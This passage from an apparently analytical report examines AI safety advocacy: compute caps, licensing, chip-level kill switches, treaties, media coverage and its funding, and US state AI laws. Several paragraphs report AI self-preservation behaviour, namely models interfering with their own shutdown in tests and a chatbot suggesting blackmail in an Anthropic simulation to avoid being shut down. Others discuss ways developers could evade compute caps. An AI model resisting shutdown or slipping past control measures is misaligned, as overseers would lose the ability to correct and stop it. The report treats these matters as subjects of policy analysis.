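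The same text lists three other parts: oversight that increases with a system's capability and risk, limits on computation, and a description of tool AI as a competitive product. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* adds limits on access. *Engineering the future* explains why FLI wants to limit access. Users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download, so Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models, much as governments restrict details of nuclear technology. To avoid leaving a few companies in charge, he proposes AI developed by governments or nonprofits, payments to people whose data trained the models, and public funds that own shares in AI companies.

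### Liability and licences that rise with risk

Aguirre's essay proposes strict liability for the developer of any system with all three dangerous properties. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, trained with little computation, or controllable. Judges could order a company to stop a dangerous project before it hurt anyone.

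He adds a five-tier licensing system. In the table, a "safety case" is a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk of serious harm stays below a set level.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
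| Strong in all three | Approval of the safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus proof of controllability and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Above the limits on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

When Aguirre published this in March 2025, he could present the fourth row as mostly a matter for the future. The leading models of late 2026 arguably belong there, because companies sell them as agents for long tasks and they work in almost every field, matching experts in many. If so, developers would have to either guarantee limited risk for products that much of the world already uses or withdraw them.

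Probably no developer could give such a guarantee. Aguirre wants developers to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as in aviation. He hopes mathematical proofs can eventually provide this, for example by showing that a person can always shut a program down. Programmers can prove such properties for fairly small pieces of software, perhaps including the software that surrounds a model. Nobody can yet prove them for the behavior of a large neural network, and a proof that the off-switch works wouldn't stop a model from persuading its operator not to use it.

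### Counting and capping computation

Licensing requires judgement, so Aguirre wants a simpler limit as a backstop. Training a powerful model takes enormous amounts of computation, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The chips required are expensive and few companies can make them, so regulators can measure computation more easily than intelligence.

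He would first require developers to declare any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) or running at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together reach that speed. Companies would begin with quarterly estimates and later attach cryptographic proof of the total computation used to each output.

The reporting requirement is the most plausible part of the proposal because the European Union already has a similar one. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

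Aguirre proposes two hard caps above the reporting level, 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the system is running. He includes the speed cap because a system that thinks thousands of times faster than its supervisors would be hard to control even if it were no smarter than they are.

In early 2025 no trained model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so the proposed cap could be described as a limit on future systems. That is probably no longer true. A data centre with 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, and in 2026 the largest developers were building on that scale. A government that adopted the cap today would probably halt projects already under way, with far more money at stake.

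The counting rules also have gaps. Aguirre would include the computation behind any AI-generated training data, so that a company could not avoid the cap by training a small model on the answers of a huge one. This is sensible, but much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and a developer who collects it cannot know how much computation went into each page. The count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so a company could hire people to edit the data and then argue that the count should restart from zero.

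Teams of AI agents raise a similar problem for the speed cap. Suppose a company runs 50 groups of agents in separate data centres, with each group using just under 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and the groups email one another their results. Under Aguirre's rules their computation should count together, since each group's work feeds into the others', but an inspector would have to read the emails to learn that the groups were sharing results.

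### What happens to a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given image-recognition score fell 2.5-fold each year. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year.

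If a dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen unaided, takes 10²⁸ FLOP when a cap of 10²⁷ comes into force, the cap blocks it with a tenfold margin. The table shows how far an agency would have to lower the cap to keep that margin, using the slower rate of 2.5.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed for the ability | Cap needed to keep a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
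| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

If nobody changes the cap, a developer can build the system legally after about two and a half years. A hundredfold margin would extend this only to five years, because each factor of ten adds two and a half years.

If the agency keeps lowering the cap, the cap would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in year five. Aguirre would originally have asked only for a report at that level, which is below most estimates of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. By then the cap would apply to universities and small companies as well as a few very large ones.

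A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would also be much harder to police than one of 10²⁷. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 290,000 H100 chips drawing about 400 megawatts, enough to power some 300,000 American homes. Electricity companies would notice the demand, and the site would show up in satellite images. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time takes about 2,900 chips drawing 4 megawatts, and the chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

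Aguirre acknowledges that if the trend in image recognition held for the most capable systems, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and he would let an international agency tighten the cap as methods improve. He also expects hardware to get cheaper, which would add to the problem. He argues that the cap would still provide "valuable time" for building better institutions. A cap might also slow the trend, because researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a new method works. But I would not count on it gaining much more than a few years, and that time would help only if governments used it to build those institutions.

 

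### Enforcement inside the chips

A cap needs some way to catch companies that ignore it, and Aguirre proposes building the rules into the hardware. Apple can already lock a stolen iPhone remotely, because the phone contains a secret key that nobody can easily extract or copy. AI chips could contain similar keys, and he lists several uses for them.

A chip could be designed to run for a limited time before it needed a new digital licence from a "governor", which could be the manufacturer or a public agency. Withholding the licence would switch off whatever was running on the chip. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to produce a signed record of how much computation a training run used.

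A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If a chip replies to a station in Tokyo within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the station and cannot be in Beijing.

Enforcement would also be easier because few companies control the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia and a few others design them. A government would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms, and ordinary computer owners would hardly notice.

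The scheme is less secure against a determined state. Thieves rarely have the equipment to extract a key from a chip, but an intelligence agency with thousands of chips and several years might manage it. Companies have also bought millions of chips that no governor controls. Aguirre thinks software updates could add a basic version of the controls to existing chips, but the chips' owners would have to install them.

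Someone also has to hold the licence keys, and Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing, but if one signature were enough, each could license its own violations. Requiring three of five signatures and giving some of the keys to neutral countries would avoid both problems, but each power would have to trust those countries with a large part of its economy.

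### Who would lift the ban?

Like the 2025 statement, the declaration does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus on superintelligence. Aguirre's essay partly answers this by proposing that an international agency set the cap on computation. The agency's member governments could agree to raise the cap if developers offered something like provable guarantees of safety, so in practice governments would decide and scientists would advise them.

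The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could take on the advisory role. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a precedent. Its authors assess the research, and its member governments approve the summary line by line. That process has produced widely trusted reports, but it takes years, and a single government can delay approval of a sentence.

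AI researchers also disagree more than climate scientists do. Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of work, yet they have disagreed publicly for years about whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many of the people who best understand the newest systems work for companies that want to sell those systems. The panel would benefit from their knowledge, but including them would create an obvious conflict of interest.

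The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Governments could easily apply a fixed date, and nobody would have to decide when the delay should end, but the safety research might finish well before or after 2040.

### China and the United States

A ban in one country would do little if developers could move to another, but none of the declaration's 33 principles mentions other countries. Aguirre addresses this problem by proposing that the American government ask companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The government would also warn other countries that it might let the companies resume if no other country followed. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency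 like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members would refuse to sell their best chips to countries that stayed out.

He argues that both powers should want this out of self-interest, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would take power from the Chinese Communist Party as surely as from the American government. An AI race therefore decides only "which nation superintelligence gets first". If both governments believed that, neither would have much reason to cheat. But a leader who thought their own engineers could control the system would see a chance of lasting military superiority. Inspections would make cheating riskier for such a leader without removing the temptation. The treaty therefore depends on persuading both governments that they could not control a superintelligence, a scientific claim that is still in dispute.

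Controls inside the chips have already met resistance in China. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Aguirre wants chips to have both features, but Nvidia denied that the H20 had them and argued publicly against kill switches in chips. China is also making its own AI chips, and the more it makes, the less it will matter whether ASML, TSMC and Nvidia cooperate.

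The US government is no more enthusiastic at present. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, notes that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must remain under human control, but that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. FLI still wants a new international agency, according to its *Policy and Research*. In the meantime, Brakel asks countries to invest in hardware verification, so that the technology is ready if the politics change. That is probably the most useful thing they can do now, since engineers may need years to develop the technology and a treaty without it would rest on trust.

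### What governments could do alone

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adapts its requests to the government it is addressing. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) urged the Trump administration to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI. He asked for mandatory off-switches, government access to information about superintelligent systems, and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including self-improving ones. FLI's summary of the submission adds a ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion, export controls, and AI free from "ideological agendas".

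The administration's plan, released that July, contained no moratorium, but it did support export controls, AI without ideological bias, and exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. FLI was not alone in asking for these, and the first two already suited the president's politics, but location checks are also part of Aguirre's scheme.

India received different advice before its summit in February 2026. Bello urged countries to develop their own capacity to audit the AI systems used within their borders, and to demand safety guarantees from developers. She suggested that emerging economies act together, because foreign companies want access to India's 900 million consumers. These economies could insist on testing before release and rule out legal personhood for AI. A planned international research centre, which supporters compare to the particle physics laboratory CERN, should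 develop its ability to evaluate safety before giving researchers access to powerful models.

By September FLI was asking every country for the same four measures. Aguirre listed licences that developers must obtain before both development and release, liability for companies and criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements. A country can exclude companies without a treaty, and losing access to a large market such as India or the European Union could be expensive for a company that ignored the requirements.

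Market exclusion works well against an unsafe chatbot, because a company has to offer the chatbot to the public to make money from it. It works badly against self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for its own research for months without selling it, and a regulator in Delhi or Brussels would have nothing to exclude. Aguirre makes a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, which can keep a dangerous system out of Europe but cannot stop an American company from developing it.

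Only the country where a laboratory operates can send inspectors into it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors in September 2026. Brakel called this an excellent first step but warned governments not to give the companies protection from liability in return. Inspectors could see which models a laboratory was using for research and how much people still supervised them, but would need legal power to stop work they objected to.

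## What do they ask of journalists, and how do they use the media?

CHT expects public attitudes to help bring about better laws and safer products, and news coverage does a lot to shape those attitudes. Yet none of the seven principles in CHT's roadmap or the five themes in FLI's declaration is about the press. The groups influence journalists indirectly, through the norms they promote to everyone and the reporting they help pay for.

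### What the norms would mean for reporters

The Center for Humane Technology's norms imply that reporters should treat a chatbot as a product rather than a person, name the company responsible for it, and avoid presenting any outcome as inevitable. On the group's podcast, Carlton called the feeling of inevitability "probably one of the worst things that could happen to us", because people who have it stop believing they can change anything. Raskin wants people to think of a better outcome as extremely difficult instead of impossible.

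Other groups share this concern. All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people who work on technology's social effects, chose "resisting inevitability and taking back control" as the theme of its annual *Responsible Tech Guide 2026* (2026). The guide is mainly for people who want to work in the field, so reporters would have to adapt its advice themselves.

An invented headline shows what the norms would change:

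> Jealous AI friend begs girl, 14, not to log off as chatbots replace friendship

If the app's maker were called Halden, an editor who followed CHT's norms might print this instead:

> Halden's companion app sent girl, 14, pleading messages each time she tried to leave

The new headline is no longer than the old one, and it leaves out a prediction about friendship that one girl's experience could not support. Readers learn which company to blame, and a reporter can check the claim against the girl's chat logs.

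But the new headline leaves out how the girl saw the situation. She may have stayed online because she thought she was hurting a friend, so the article needs to explain that, preferably in her own words. The headline also omits the wider trend, which matters if most teenagers have tried such apps. And naming Halden may suggest that its staff wrote the messages or wanted them sent, when the model may have produced them without anyone at the company knowing. The reporter would have to ask what Halden's tests found.

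The norm against humanising AI is harder to follow when an AI system acts on its own. Harris himself told podcast listeners that companies are building AIs that are "currently disobeying commands", which is how people talk about a soldier or a child. A reporter could instead write that the program kept running after engineers told it to stop, which is just as alarming and doesn't require guessing at the program's motives.

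Reporters can include forecasts without presenting the outcome as inevitable. "AI will replace 10,000 bank clerks" is a poor sentence if a bank's directors voted to cut 10,000 jobs. If an economist predicts the cuts, the reporter can name the economist and say what the prediction assumes.

### Advice from journalism bodies

Journalists had already given each other much of this advice. In 2023 the Associated Press added guidance on covering AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. The AP asks reporters to explain how well a tool works, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. It also advises them to check a company's claims about the power of its technology before quoting them, and to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI systems.

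Three writers who have investigated AI gave similar advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, they told reporters to question the data behind a system and look into the developer's labour practices. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher they interviewed, said reporters who repeat what a developer tells them become "a PR machine".

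The main difference is that journalism bodies distrust alarm as well as hype. Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who wrote the AP guidance, told the Reuters Institute that coverage was in a hype cycle, or "what some might call a doom cycle". AP advises against focusing entirely on the distant future at the expense of present concerns. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, runs AI courses for journalists that aim to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism", according to its *AI Accountability Network*.

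AP's distinction between present and future is harder to apply now than it was in 2023. Researchers have since watched models interfere with their own shutdown in tests, so a reporter can cover loss of control by describing an experiment. But reporters should be as sceptical of advocates as they are of companies. If FLI says an experiment shows that AI is escaping control, the reporter should find out what instructions the researchers gave the model and how often it behaved that way.

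No newsroom has to follow this advice. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (May 2026) reported that journalism organisations had not issued consistent ethical standards for covering AI. Cade Metz of the New York Times told the outlet that he was "essentially the only reporter" at the paper covering AI when ChatGPT came out. Reporters on every other beat have since had to learn about AI quickly.

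### How framing affects readers

There is good evidence that companies once dominated AI coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, then at Oxford, examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Coverage of AI's dangers increased after ChatGPT's release, so the balance may have changed, but the 2018 figures support AP's warning about company claims.

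Critics of FLI's 2023 pause letter feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

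That is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. Extinction could still crowd other risks out of the news, because an editor with one reporter and one free slot may choose a story about it over one about a biased hiring tool. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect.

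The evidence on humanising language is mixed. Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and others in purely technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. This counts against a common argument for avoiding such language, which is that it misleads people into trusting machines.

CHT's argument about responsibility has better support. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,000, and many news reports treated the software as the artist. Ziv Epstein and colleagues later found in experiments that describing an AI system as a tool or as an agent changed how people divided credit and responsibility between the system and the humans involved. This evidence concerns art, and suicides are a very different case, but a reporter who writes that "the AI" did something may well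 affect whom readers blame.

Much less is known about how readers respond to other reporting choices. In the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *AI Literacy & Communication*, a working group of journalists and researchers called for more studies, including on how news stories affect public understanding of AI.

### The film, the podcast and the Human Movement

The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* has brought CHT's argument to a much wider audience than a policy report could. Daniel Roher, who directed the Oscar-winning documentary *Navalny*, made it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI's builders and critics what kind of world his child will live in. Harris and Raskin appear in the film. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later streamed on Peacock.

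By April its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of how many people watched the film, especially since studios often pay to show trailers as advertisements. It isn't comparable with the audience figures for *The Social Dilemma*.

Raskin says the film represents every side "not just fairly, but strongly", including people excited by AI's benefits, but he is not a neutral judge because he is interviewed in it. The Center for Humane Technology's use of the film is less balanced, which is reasonable for an advocacy group. Its page for viewers offers a discussion guide and suggests reading the roadmap or joining the Human Movement next. The page lists a varied set of allies, including Fairplay, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for Defense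 of Democracies, a national security think tank.

CHT applies the term "the Human Movement" to almost any resistance to technology that works against people. On the podcast, Harris's examples include turning a phone's screen grey, graffiti on advertisements for AI products, and national bans on social media for children. Raskin adds the example of putting down a phone on a plane to smile at a baby.

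Such a broad definition lets everyone feel they already belong, which could help people who find the subject overwhelming. It also makes the movement's size and success almost impossible to measure, because Australia's politicians did not need CHT's movement to restrict social media, and many people who turn their screens grey only want to sleep better.

The hosts' most specific request was that American listeners research candidates before the midterm elections and press them to take positions on AI. Harris wanted politicians' phones to ring constantly. He and Raskin avoided recommending a candidate because CHT's tax status forbids it, but Raskin reduced the choice to "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?" Those questions wouldn't help a voter choose between two candidates who both want to protect children from chatbots but disagree about product liability.

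CHT's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, gives the group much more room to explain its policies than a news interview would. In the 52-minute episode on the roadmap, Harris and Raskin present several of them as ways to avoid the plots of famous films:

- A "No WALL-E" law would protect people's attention from products that exploit it.
- A "Prevent Her" law would ban human-like design and make companies liable for suicides.
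- A "No Blade Runner" law would reserve legal rights for humans and nature, and hold whoever launches an AI agent responsible for it.

Harris also thinks AI agents should have something like a driver's licence, so that officials can trace one that causes damage.

The film titles are easy to remember, and a listener who has seen *Her* needs no explanation of emotional dependence on a chatbot. But the titles also make it easy to overlook how much work remains. Before "No WALL-E" could become a legal rule, legislators would have to decide which features exploit attention and which are simply enjoyable. The films may also undermine CHT's own norm, since in most of them the AI is a character with feelings or plans.

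### Advertising and paid creators

FLI spends more directly on persuasion. On 9 February 2026 it announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin said the aim was to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley and reach people who already felt AI's effects.

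All five states also had Senate elections in November 2026, when candidates would have been paying close attention to what voters saw on television. The campaign could make them discuss AI. The five states have about 30 million residents, so even if FLI spent the whole $8 million there, that would be about 27 cents per person.

FLI also pays people who already have an audience. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* offers support for YouTube explainers, TikTok accounts, newsletters and podcasts, and creators must disclose the funding. The Inquirer reported that FLI had funded 30 projects through the program by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Since September, FLI has prioritized content about the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and the potential for people to lose control of advanced AI.

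FLI made a separate $250,000 grant to bring storytellers into mass-media coverage of AI safety, according to its *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

Paying creators can be an efficient way to reach people. All the 2025 and 2026 videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group separate from FLI, had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Creators who accept a sponsorship don't necessarily share the sponsor's fears. SciShow's Hank Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

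Competition for views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a reference to another detail in Anthropic's research. It then reached 10 million views. The scenarios were simulations and nobody was in danger, but a viewer could easily miss that with "murder" in the title, which an AP editor would probably have rejected.

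Creators can also make the subject less remote. Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator whose audience is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI's effects on work. She attended an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. The requirement covered automation as well as catastrophe, so she could take part without making videos about extinction.

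### Who pays for AI journalism?

Advocacy money is more controversial in newsrooms because readers expect reporters to be independent of the people they cover. The main dispute is over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that trains reporters and places them at established news organisations.

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* explains that fellows take a three-month course on AI and journalism and then work in a newsroom for nine months. Most earn $75,000 to $120,000. Tarbell pays them, so a newsroom short of money gains a specialist at little cost. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, CBS News and NBC News.

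In autumn 2025 an NBC fellow reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including FLI. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding of the reporting, not the reporting itself, because FLI was a donor to Tarbell, which funded the work. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

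Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* puts Tarbell's total funding at about $26 million, of which FLI gave $150,000, less than 1%. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89%, and FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave 8%. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), FLI's money was for grants to established journalists investigating AI's current and future harms, a separate programme from the fellowship. This weakens OpenAI's complaint but does not remove it, because a donation to one programme can free up money for another.

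Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving's communications director, a former executive editor of Time, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. An executive at another outlet accused OpenAI of looking for a conspiracy instead of examining itself.

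Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think carefully before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of their work.

The strongest attack on the fellows' work came from the conservative Washington Examiner. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But the Examiner didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also write a great deal about regulation. Its examples included deepfakes, students cheating and the energy used by data centres, which any technology reporter might cover. The review can't show that the donors' money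 changed what NBC or Bloomberg published.

Funders can influence coverage even under a rule against interfering with stories, because they help decide which subject gets another reporter and who might get the job. The Tarbell Center says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but it has also advertised for applicants who are concerned about the risks of advanced AI. In an appeal to donors, it listed journalists' scepticism about such risks as a problem and said it wanted AI reporting to have at least the urgency of reporting on climate change.

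This influence could grow. In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, as first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Tarbell will give $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 to an NPR desk covering power and influence. Its earlier reporting grants were for no more than $20,000.

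Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before. One of the new fund's priorities is reporting on how AI companies and their political allies influence American politics. The influence of the safety movement's donors is also an important subject, and a newsroom that takes Tarbell's money should be willing to investigate both.

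AI companies fund journalism too. In September 2026 OpenAI committed another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to AI fellowships in local newsrooms run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported a further commitment in July and disclosed that OpenAI was also helping to pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. This money largely helps newsrooms use AI or stay in business, so it is less directly tied to coverage of AI than Tarbell's, but an editor might still hesitate to offend a company that helps fund their newsroom.

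The Pulitzer Center offers reporters an alternative. Its nine AI fellows for 2026–27 each receive up to $25,000 to investigate subjects such as surveillance and government use of AI. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". The center therefore agrees with CHT about inevitability, but it treats talk of extinction, which FLI pays creators to explain, as serving the industry. The center also has its own opinions and funders. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the center's AI reporting. Readers of its fellows' work therefore need disclosures as well.

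NBC could have avoided much of the trouble by disclosing Tarbell's funding when it first published the story. It could also have given the story to a reporter whose salary didn't come from an organisation that FLI helped to fund. Small newsrooms may not have another reporter who understands AI, but they can all disclose who paid for the work.

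## Which proposals have become law, and what part did the groups play?

CHT and FLI pay for podcasts, advertisements and videos largely because they want legislation. By December 2026, American states had enacted weaker versions of several of their proposals. Congress had passed a law against sexual deepfakes but little else the groups had proposed, and no government had banned superintelligence. State legislators, bereaved parents, unions and AI companies were campaigning at the same time as the two groups, so timing alone is weak evidence of who caused these outcomes.

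### The law in December 2026

The table sets the main proposals beside the nearest American law.

| Proposal | Nearest law | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that a system must pass before release | California SB 53 (in force January 2026), New York RAISE Act (January 2027), Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, audits from 2028) | The largest developers publish a safety plan, report on each new model and disclose serious incidents; Illinois adds a yearly outside audit | No pass mark, and no approval before release |
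| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 and SB 315 | Developers must not punish staff who report catastrophic risks, and must give them an anonymous internal channel | California protects only staff who work on those risks; there is no federal AI whistleblower law |
| Chatbot rules for minors | California SB 243 (January 2026) | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users; known minors get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Human-like design stays legal |
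| Age checks | California AB 1043 (January 2027) | Device software asks for the user's age at set-up and passes an age bracket to apps | Nobody has to verify the answer |
| No legal personhood for AI | Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) | The state may not treat AI as a legal person | No federal rule |
| Control over one's own likeness | Federal Take It Down Act (May 2025) and laws in at least 45 states | Publishing sexual deepfakes is a crime, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | The federal act covers only intimate images |
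| Labels on AI content | California SB 942 (August 2026) | Large providers embed a hidden marker in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Visible labels are optional, and text is exempt |
| Ban on superintelligence | None | Nothing | The whole proposal |

The gap in the first row matters most because both groups want developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report serious incidents to state officials within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

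A company could do all of this and still release a model that had failed the company's own tests. Illinois comes closest to an outside check, because it is the only state that makes developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the auditors only check whether companies follow their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If one laboratory promises three months of tests for biological weapons risk and stops after two, while its rival promises a week and completes it, the auditor would fault only the first. That gives both laboratories a reason to promise less.

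These laws also don't cover the harm CHT talks about most. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in a year, one at a time, would not meet that definition. Families bereaved in this way still have to rely on chatbot laws such as SB 243 and on the courts.

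States have done even less about CHT's principle that AI should augment workers. Connecticut now requires employers announcing mass layoffs to tell the state whether the cuts are related to AI. The rule doesn't discourage employers from replacing staff, but it could give officials some of the information they would need to run the tax credits CHT proposes.

### Checking CHT's counts

On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Harris said that nine states had introduced bills to restrict AI personhood and that 45 had addressed sexual deepfakes. The deepfake figure is sound, since Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) gives the same number for July 2025, up from 32 that January. If anything, Harris's count was out of date by the following April.

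"Addressed" covers a wide range of laws, though. For example, Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists an Arkansas law that extends the state's child pornography statutes to AI images that people cannot distinguish from a real child, but such a law does not help adult victims.

Harris's figure of nine is weaker evidence of progress because it counts bills rather than laws. It is also hard to check because he didn't name the states. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* reports that, on average, fewer than 15% of state bills become law, so nine bills would ordinarily produce about one law.

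Neither group started the trend. Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022, the year before CHT turned to AI. The same sentence of its law denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements". Utah's legislators acted in 2024, after campaigners had proposed legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. Raskin wants to reserve legal rights for humans and nature, so these laws match his position on AI but not on nature.

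### How Washington tried to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Future of Life Institute said this would give large technology companies "a free pass for the next decade". CHT's Carlton objected that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. Senators considered cutting it to five years, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

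*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them.

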